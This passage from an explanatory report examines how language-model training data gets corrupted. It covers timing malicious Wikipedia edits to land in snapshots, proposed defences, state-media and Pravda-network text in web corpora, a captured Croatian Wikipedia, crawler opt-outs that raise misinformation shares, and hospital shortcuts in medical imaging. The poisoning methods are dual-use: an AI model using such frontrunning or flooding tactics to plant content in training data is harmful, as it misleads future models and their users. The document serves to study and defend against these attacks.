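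Suppose someone changes the date of a battle at 2:00 p.m. and an editor restores it at 2:10. If the copying program reaches the article at 2:05, the snapshot permanently contains the wrong date. The correction appears only in the next snapshot, which a trainer may never download. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was more than two and a half years old when the models came out, so its data could have kept such an error for that long after the website was corrected.

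Random vandalism rarely ends up in a snapshot. In the edits that Carlini and colleagues studied, vandalism lasted about 2.5 hours on average before someone reverted it. The snapshot program copied each article twice a month, and a month has about 730 hours, so an edit made at a random moment that lasts 2.5 hours has a chance of about 2 × 2.5 / 730, or 0.7%, of being copied. But the program followed a regular, documented schedule. Someone who can predict roughly when it will reach an article can make an edit shortly beforehand, leaving editors much less time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

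The researchers estimated that if an attacker tried to poison every English Wikipedia article once, 6.5% of the malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. They based this on how predictable the timing of past snapshots was and how quickly editors had reverted changes between January 2021 and June 2022. They made no edits themselves, because testing the attack on Wikipedia would have harmed the site.

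The researchers expected a real attacker to do worse, because their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocks on vandals' internet addresses, and because they chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and where the records left the copying time uncertain, they assumed the case least favourable to the attacker. The limits on editing would mainly stop someone who wanted to change thousands of articles, and would hardly affect someone who wanted to change the article on a single battle.

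The same calculation for 35 other languages gave rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of them. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the process more regular. Some of the lowest rates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be too low because these editions have few edits, so the researchers couldn't determine copying times precisely and again assumed the worst case for the attacker. Blocks and speed limits would reduce these rates too. But training data in these languages also depends more on Wikipedia, since there is less other text. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, learned its 104 languages from Wikipedia alone.

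### How long editors take to revert

Reversion times vary widely around the average of 2.5 hours. In the data that Carlini and colleagues studied, editors made about half of the reversions within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day. The researchers identified reversions by typical words in editors' comments, so the data include honest mistakes as well as vandalism. The data leave out bad edits that nobody ever noticed, which stay in every later snapshot.

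More recent figures suggest that many bad edits last longer than a few minutes. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) followed 33,452 newcomers and examined their article edits that were undone within 48 hours. Those reverted by another editor had lasted a median of 105 minutes. This doesn't mean that editors have become slower since 2022, because the study covers only newcomers. Many of their reverted edits are probably clumsy rather than malicious, so they may be harder to spot than an obscenity.

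### Random order and waiting periods

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the copying process. The simpler one is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker who knows the day of the copying can't predict the hour at which a given article will be copied. If the copying takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being live when the article is copied. The researchers conclude that random order would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker doesn't use extra accounts to repeat the edit after each reversion.

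The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% they estimated for the unprotected process. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 6.5% rests on assumptions that deliberately favour the defender and the 10% is a simple average. Still, the figures give little reason to expect much from copying in random order within a single day. The benefit grows if the copying takes longer, and over ten days the same calculation gives about 1%.

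The second proposal is a holding period. Wikimedia would make a first copy, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. A five-minute wait would give editors time to revert about 50% of the bad edits, and a one-day wait about 90%. A day's delay would matter little to trainers, since models often train on snapshots that are months or years old. Wikimedia would have to ignore other editors' corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

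Neither change stops a subtle false claim that editors overlook, and articles with few readers may need a much longer wait. A holding period also doesn't help when one group controls a language edition for years, because its members would be the trusted editors.

### What security agencies ask for and what Wikimedia has done

NSA and its partners adopted most of these proposals in guidance that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that curators attach a hash to every item in a list and regularly download the items again to look for changes. It also recommends that trainers discard anything that fails the hash check. NSA doesn't estimate how many good images would be lost this way. It also repeats the 6.5% figure for Wikipedia without mentioning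 the blocks and speed limits that would reduce that figure.

For sites such as Wikipedia, the NSA recommends copying pages in random order and freezing edits long enough for review. Freezing the live encyclopedia would also stop honest editors, so it is more practical to hold back the copy, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. Trainers should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. For general web crawls, the NSA advises organisations that can't examine the data themselves not to use it until there is a system for establishing trust.

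In their January 2026 report on the US intelligence programme, Reese and colleagues recommend a broader set of safeguards: careful selection of data sources, checks on where a model came from, and monitoring of its behaviour, since no single safeguard is sufficient.

Wikimedia changed its snapshots that same month, but not in the way NSA had recommended. According to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page in Phabricator, its public task tracker, Wikimedia ended the mid-month snapshots and began to publish files from a new export system. It marked some of the old files as deprecated, meaning that users should switch to the new ones. However, an engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove the old system's main file of current articles, an obvious choice for anyone who wants encyclopedia text.

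Copying Wikipedia once a month instead of twice lowers the chance that random vandalism ends up in some snapshot from about 0.7% to 0.3%. But an edit timed to land in a snapshot is no harder to make, and an error that gets in stays in the newest snapshot for a month.

The new system takes its text from an internal database that Wikimedia updates every day, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) explains. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), Wikimedia built the system to guarantee a level of service and retire the old export. The descriptions of the new system mention neither a random order nor a holding period. The 6.5% estimate applies to the old process, and it would take new measurements to determine how predictable the new one is.

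The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, which engineers added in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These let a trainer confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, including any errors, but many users may not make even basic checks. In September 2025, a fault made one English Wikipedia file about 75 gigabytes instead of the usual 25, and a volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator guessed that 99% of users would not notice.

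Trainers could apply their own holding period without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one, because the new exports include each article's full history. They could select the latest version that stood for at least a day before anyone reverted it. This would take far more processing than using the current text, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists faults in the history data, including duplicate titles. Some fast-changing articles might have no recent version that lasted a day.

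Wikimedia Enterprise's *New API Features April 2023* (2023) describes another option, a score that Wikimedia's commercial data service added for the risk that editors will revert a given version. A trainer could hold back versions with a high score and use an earlier one. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that such signals provide context and are not judgements about whether an edit is good. A false date in the right format, with a plausible source, might well get a low score.

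## Publishers that slant their pages or shut crawlers out

Hashes and holding periods protect a trainer from people who change a source without its owner's consent, but not from an owner who slants it. A government can tell newspapers what to print, and the administrators of a small Wikipedia edition can decide which version of history it carries. An owner can also withdraw a source, as many newspapers have done by telling AI crawlers to stay away. The remaining sources then make up a larger share of the pool, whether or not they are reliable.

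### State media in open corpora

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies to test whether government control of the press affects what language models write. Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so the researchers started with CulturaX, an open corpus built from five collections of crawled pages. They compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with news articles scripted by the Chinese state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

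*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compared documents with state articles by a method that its companion website explains. A program split each text into runs of five words, then compared each document's set of runs with that of each state article. The score, cosine similarity, is 0 if two texts share no runs and 1 if their runs are identical. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For two texts of equal length in which no run repeats, 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their runs. Both a full reprint and a page that quotes a speech at length can therefore match.

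About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate reached 24% among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee). The overall rate is about 41 times the share of documents that came from the Chinese Wikipedia domain. However, this comparison counts matching text on any website but leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

Counting by domain gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for pages on the websites of state and public media. These websites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The corpora differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but a gap like this would appear if most state-written text came from other websites that reprint it. A trainer who removed the outlets' own domains would miss the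 reprints.

State outlets supply a much larger share of the text in languages with little text online. The table shows their share of FineWeb-2 pages in eight languages, and how much of that share came from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. State Media Monitor, a database of state media, rates the other outlets as independent.

| Language | Pages from state and public media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
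|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A small share of a whole corpus can also be a large share of the text on one subject. State and public media make up between about 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Li and colleagues collected English articles from controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine, 215,984 of them Russian and only 4,066 Ukrainian. They used a program to extract individual factual statements and grouped them by topic. In most of the topics about Crimea, 95% to 99% of the statements came from Russian outlets. One of these was that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, whereas a statement from a Ukrainian outlet was that Russia had annexed it. These percentages don't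 cover all the text about Crimea in a model's training data, because the count leaves out private newspapers, which have also written a great deal on the subject.

### Whether state text changes a model's answers

Finding such text in an open corpus does not prove that commercial models trained on it. To look for traces, Waight and colleagues gave models the first half of each of 2,000 phrases, 1,000 typical of state media and 1,000 of general Chinese web text. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page of the companion site, a phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant editing fewer than 40% of its characters. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models completed 3% to 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones.

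This suggests that the phrases were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show which sources they came from. Official slogans recur in fixed wording, so they are easier to complete than ordinary sentences. Critics also quote them, so a model may have learned a slogan from an unofficial source. When the team repeated the test in 2026, newer models completed more phrases. Some of that increase may come from the method, because the team explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed longer answers.

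The researchers measured the effect of the text directly by giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted state news, another on other state-controlled news and a third on general web text from CulturaX. They asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra documents made no difference, each version's answers would be more favourable about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the version trained on them gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons.

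*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that scripted news, other state news and general web text all moved the answers in the same direction, so some of the shift towards 80% comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text, and this order is better evidence about state media. The shift also spread to other languages, mostly those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

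*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, gives the example of a model asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, but after the extra training it answered that China is a democracy. The researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In an ordinary pretraining run, 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of other documents and would probably have much less effect.

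Two further studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which question language each answer came from. In 75.3% of pairs about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to the Chinese government. On other subjects, the result did not differ meaningfully from chance. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked chatbots.

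The last study, described in *Cross-National Audit*, covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. It used about 135 political questions per country, each asked in English and in the national language. Another model compared the two answers, translated into the same language, and judged which was kinder to the country's leaders or institutions. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the kinder one.

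Most of the 2026 models in the repeat of this study came out after the original paper's models had been retired, and the pattern held for GPT-5.5, among others. But the repeat excluded questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so about a third of the evidence on DeepSeek's model is missing, quite possibly from the most sensitive questions.

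Only the Llama experiment changed the training data and measured the effect, so it is the only direct causal evidence about state text. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese training text differs from English text in many ways besides state control, and developers may have tuned their models less carefully in one language than in the other. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom could also differ from the others in how much text exists in their languages or how people there write about politics.

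The researchers accept that no single study proves their case. The Llama experiment shows that the mechanism can work, and the other studies found what one would expect if it did. State media is therefore a likely cause of part of the difference between languages, though nobody has measured how large a part. The researchers also have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, and censorship meant only to control what citizens read would have produced the same corpus.

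### The Pravda network

The operators of the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, seem to be targeting AI models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. Later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from that year. Because few people read the sites, the investigators concluded that the main aim was to flood training data, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

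A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that the network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. About 80% of the edition's sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram, some of them run by Russian state media.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a web archive used for training data, for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full list of its pages for crawlers to follow, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the domain more highly.

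Forty thousand pages are equal to only 0.002% of even a single monthly crawl of two billion pages. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that they will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible on subjects with little other coverage, but the audit could not test it because the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

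Researchers could test older material by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. When they did this with a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023. This repetition probably helped the model memorise it, though other websites may also have carried the text.

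The same test failed for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, but the model reproduced none of them in testing. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. Either way, the number of archived pages does not reliably predict what a model will repeat.

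Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Common Crawl archived its pages without their text, because the pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run. But Glassbridge's sites also carry paid press releases that don't need a script. The model almost exactly reproduced one in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

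Later operators may plan for crawlers more carefully. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Russian influence operators' leaked plans for what they called Project 2026. The documents came from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions. A Spanish version of the same Bloomberg report, Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, adds details. A plan for Germany mentioned 200,000 web pages already created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. For Armenia, the agency proposed a clone of Wikipedia with pro-Russian passages in the most-read articles. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company has since suspended. These plans and targets are the agency's own, and it has reason to make its work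 look effective if it wants more funding.

### Training data and live search

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned the claim in training or because it found the claim in a web search while answering the user. A developer can block a website from search results within a day, but a model that has already learned from the site's text needs new training. Many reports of "groomed" chatbots don't distinguish between these two causes.

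In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study from later that year, disputes both the figure and the explanation for it. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. It argues instead that chatbots repeat such claims when asked about a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have written little or nothing.

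The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two locations, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the link to support a claim. All 34 answers came from prompts about narrow or obscure stories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of prompts.

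That argument is weaker than it looks, because a data void and a deliberate campaign can both be part of the cause. Flooding the web with text works best on subjects that few others write about. The study's 416 answers also came from only 13 distinct prompts. And all four chatbots could search the web, so a link to a Pravda page shows what the search returned, not what the model had learned in training.

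A newer test shows how much the choice of questions matters. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested two models with web search, using only questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. One question was whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye in Ukraine, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, often with a warning or an attribution. They presented the claims as true in about 20% and 34% of answers, respectively. Mistral Large was asked about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from a denial to a plain yes.

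GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude from its searches. With the list, only one answer drew on search results from those sites, compared with 30 of 34 without it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that other websites carry the same claims.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) studied 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained annotators had marked which ones supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of these because mainstream websites carried such narratives too. Language models that classified the results by their content did better. The best scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Smaller models often misclassified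 pages about a narrative as endorsing it.

Some developers block sites during training anyway. The TildeOpen team removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered its Russian data by topic. The team knew of no earlier language model whose developers had done this. Blocking takes little effort and removes thousands of near-identical pages at once, so it is worthwhile even if it misses reprints. It also requires the developer to decide which governments' media count as propaganda, or to leave that decision to the EU by adopting its sanctions list.

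Other governments have noticed the same opportunity. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reported on an Israel-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to find. It targets live search, where an essay can have an effect within days. Text meant for training may take a year or more to reach users, and its writer may never learn whether it worked.

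### Wikipedias with few independent editors

Unlike state media, which appear under a publisher's name, Croatian Wikipedia had the name and appearance of a neutral encyclopedia while a small group of administrators slanted it. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment of the case. The group had effective control of the edition from 2011 to 2020 and seems to have consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". They filled articles with radical-right views and historical revisionism, blocked editors who objected and reverted their changes.

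The usual protections against vandalism made this worse, because the people who could revert edits and lock pages were the ones doing the damage. A holding period would only have preserved the group's text. Google trained its multilingual BERT model, released in 2018, on the Croatian edition during those years.

A comparison with other editions would have been more useful. Serbian Wikipedia is about the same size and age, covers much of the same history in a closely related language, and did not fall under such a group's control. Where the two editions disagreed about a wartime camp or a politician, a trainer could have flagged the article for a historian to check. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy, since editions often translate from each other.

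Editors complained in Croatian and to the wider Wikimedia community. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quoted the assessment's conclusion that the community's system for resolving such disputes had failed and that no adequate alternative existed. The Foundation eventually banned the administrator at the centre of the group, but the ban does not correct copies that trainers made before 2020.

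Smaller Wikipedia editions can become unreliable even when no one has a political aim. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the Greenlandic edition with machine translations, and that Wikimedia's language committee had decided to close it. Volunteers working in four African languages told the magazine that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

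Errors in such text can pass from one translation program to the next. A program makes mistakes in a language where it has little training data. Its users paste the output into that language's Wikipedia, and developers then train the next program on the result because few other texts exist. In a language with only a few thousand articles, the errors may be a large part of what a model learns, and there may be no editor with time to find them.

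### How publishers shut crawlers out

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing their names in robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, and the owner has to name each one separately or bar all of them, including search engines. Some publishers therefore add active blocking, in which their server refuses requests from any crawler that identifies itself by name. A crawler that gives a false name may still get through.

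Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how often reputable news sites and misinformation sites block AI crawlers. They drew 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which mostly assesses English-language media. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

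The table shows the May 2025 rates for individual crawlers and the results of a separate test of active blocking. For that test, the researchers requested each site's homepage under a crawler's name and checked whether the server refused.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars OpenAI's GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| robots.txt bars Common Crawl's CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% |
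| robots.txt bars Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 42.2% | 3.0% |
| Server refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Server refuses Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Popularity does not fully explain the gap in robots.txt. Ten of the 14 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains set no limits on AI crawlers. But the two groups actively blocked ClaudeBot about equally often. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both of Anthropic's crawlers this way, only one had also barred them in robots.txt. Perhaps many of these sites' owners never chose to block the crawlers, and a hosting or security company does it for them.

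### How withdrawals shift a pool

Suppose a pool draws on 1,000 news sites of equal size, 100 of which publish misinformation. In the notation used for pooled sources, N is 1,000 and α, the share of corrupted sources, is 0.1. If Common Crawl's crawler obeys every robots.txt file and the sites bar it at the rates in the table, about 465 of the 900 reputable sites remain, along with 97 of the 100 misinformation sites. N falls to about 562, and α rises to 97/562, or about 0.17.

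In general, if the reputable sites withdraw at rate r and the misinformation sites at rate s, the new share is

α′ = α(1 − s) / [α(1 − s) + (1 − α)(1 − r)]

The misinformation sites have added no pages, and three of them have left the pool. Their share grows only because r is larger than s. If the collector ignored robots.txt and faced only active blocking of ClaudeBot, r would be 24.8%, s would be 25.6%, and α would stay at about 10%. A collector who obeys robots.txt can therefore end up with a higher share of misinformation than one who ignores it.

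Sites in real pools differ in size, so the shift can be much larger when a few big publishers leave. Li and colleagues give an example from English-language state and public media. In FineWeb's crawls from late 2016 to mid-2024, about 60% of these pages came from controlled outlets and 40% from independent ones such as the BBC. By mid-2025, the controlled share had reached 93%, or about 13 controlled pages for every independent one, up from 1.5. The number of independent pages had fallen several-fold, while the number of controlled pages had changed much less. The researchers consider opt-outs from crawling the likely cause.

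Part of the longer trend depends on how outlets are labeled. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, in which the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, changed from independent to controlled. With the 2025 labels, the controlled share of state and public media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With the 2022 labels, it rose from 33% to 82%. The shift is large either way, but state and public media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 crawls.

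Withdrawals also take effect slowly. A new line in robots.txt stops future visits, but older copies of the site stay in Common Crawl's archive and in datasets built from it. Olmo 3, for example, drew on 104 crawls. The loss therefore affects coverage of recent events most. A model may be trained on a newspaper's reporting for 2022 but only on other sources for 2026.

### Licences and supply agreements

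Publishers that shut crawlers out can still sell developers access to their pages. If a developer in the example above bought licences from 200 of the 435 reputable sites that had withdrawn, N would rise to 762 and α would fall from 17% to about 13%. For developers who couldn't afford licences, α would stay at 17%. Licensing therefore tends to give large companies better pools than universities and open projects that rely on public crawls.

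Reddit decides who may collect the posts its users write. Before going public in 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. That year it announced agreements with Google and OpenAI and told crawlers without an agreement to stay away. Buyers receive jokes, errors and covert advertising along with good advice. A licence gives them the right to use a record and usually establishes its origin, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

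Wikimedia's agreements are different because anyone may already reuse Wikipedia's text under a free licence. Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise pay for fast, reliable delivery in a convenient format. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. Free snapshots remain available, so other developers can still train on Wikipedia. The paid service can improve accuracy, since customers can receive a correction soon after an editor makes it.

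### The EU's public summary of training data

Outsiders can study these shifts in open corpora such as FineWeb, but most commercial developers do not publish their data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

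The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their own crawling, including the crawlers' names and the period of collection. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers that license data commercially must disclose that they do so and what kinds of content the licences cover, but not who granted them.

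Such a list could answer some of the questions DFRLab had to investigate by prompting a model. A domain with thousands of archived pages, such as the Pravda network's English site, would probably rank in the top tenth if a large developer had scraped it, because most domains contribute only a few pages. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 33.1 million domains, so a list of the top tenth at that scale would have more than three million entries. Readers could easily search it for a known name but would have trouble finding an unknown network.

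The summary is less useful for measuring slant. The template includes domain names but not the number of pages from each, so nobody could calculate from the summary how far withdrawals had shifted a pool. The summary also would not reveal the state-scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found by comparing text, because a reprint appears under the website that copied it.

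## Models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

Pooling scans from two hospitals can mislead a model even if both hospitals report every scan accurately. If far more of one hospital's patients have the disease and its scanner leaves a recognisable mark on each image, the model can predict the disease from the mark. Researchers call such a mark a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The pooled model can therefore make wrong predictions even when α, the share of corrupted sources, is zero.

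### How honest hospitals differ

To examine a tumour, a laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, cuts it into thin slices, stains them with two dyes and scans the slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain that the dye recipe, staining time and scanner settings vary between sites. They studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Among the patients with breast cancer, age, ancestry, tumour subtype and the share whose disease progressed within three years also varied by site.

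Hospitals also differ in whom they test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network at Indiana University. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were taken with portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

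The labels followed different rules too. For Mount Sinai, a program labelled a scan positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH's program was stricter, and in Indiana people read the reports. By these labels, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues believe that differences in both patients and labelling contributed to this gap, but they couldn't say how much each did.

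Part of the reason is that trainers can't adjust for differences that weren't recorded. The NIH data don't include the number of scans that came from inpatients, and the Indiana data include the patient's sex for only 1,122 of 3,807 scans.

Disease rates often differ widely between collections. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the rates in four public X-ray collections that researchers often combine. Fluid around the lungs appears in 6.0% of scans in one and 40.3% in another.

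### A rule that sees only the hospital

Suppose 3,000 of hospital A's 10,000 scans come from ill patients, compared with 100 of hospital B's 10,000. A rule that ignores the images and gives every patient at A the same score, and every patient at B a lower one, would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.78 on the pooled scans, where 0.5 is chance.

The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

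The pool contains 3,100 ill and 16,900 healthy patients, which makes 52.39 million pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 29.7 million of them (3,000 × 9,900), the ill patient is at A and the healthy one is at B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 0.7 million (100 × 7,000), the ill patient is at B and the healthy one is at A, so the rule ranks them incorrectly. In the other 21.99 million, both patients are at the same hospital, so they tie.

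AUC = (29.7 + 21.99 / 2) / 52.39 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The rule can't help a doctor at A tell which patients need treatment, even though its AUC of 0.78 across both hospitals would suggest a moderately useful medical test.

More generally, if p and q are the shares of all ill and all healthy patients who are at A, the rule's AUC is 1/2 + (p − q)/2. This is 1/2, no better than chance, when both hospitals have the same disease rate, because p then equals q, and it rises to 1 when all the ill patients are at A and all the healthy ones are at the other hospital.

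A real model would combine the hospital's mark with signs of disease, so it would tend to score healthy patients at A too high and ill patients at B too low. The second error is probably more dangerous, because B has few ill patients and its staff may not expect to find one.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three institutions

Zech and colleagues were the first to show clearly, with real scans, that a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease. They used 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's.

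One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looks different at each hospital. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

They then trained networks to detect pneumonia, using scans from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table shows the AUC of each network on scans that were not in its training data.

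| Trained on | NIH scans | Mount Sinai scans | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network had an AUC of 0.931, but ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate already gave 0.861 on the same scans. Within each hospital, the pooled network did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data. At Indiana, which had supplied no training data, the pooled network's AUC fell to 0.815.

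Even so, 0.815 was the highest of the three results at Indiana. This might be luck, since only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap widely. The study shows that the score on the pooled test was far too optimistic, but it doesn't show that pooling made the network worse for new patients.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The "hospital alone" column shows the result of applying the formula above to these rates.

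| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
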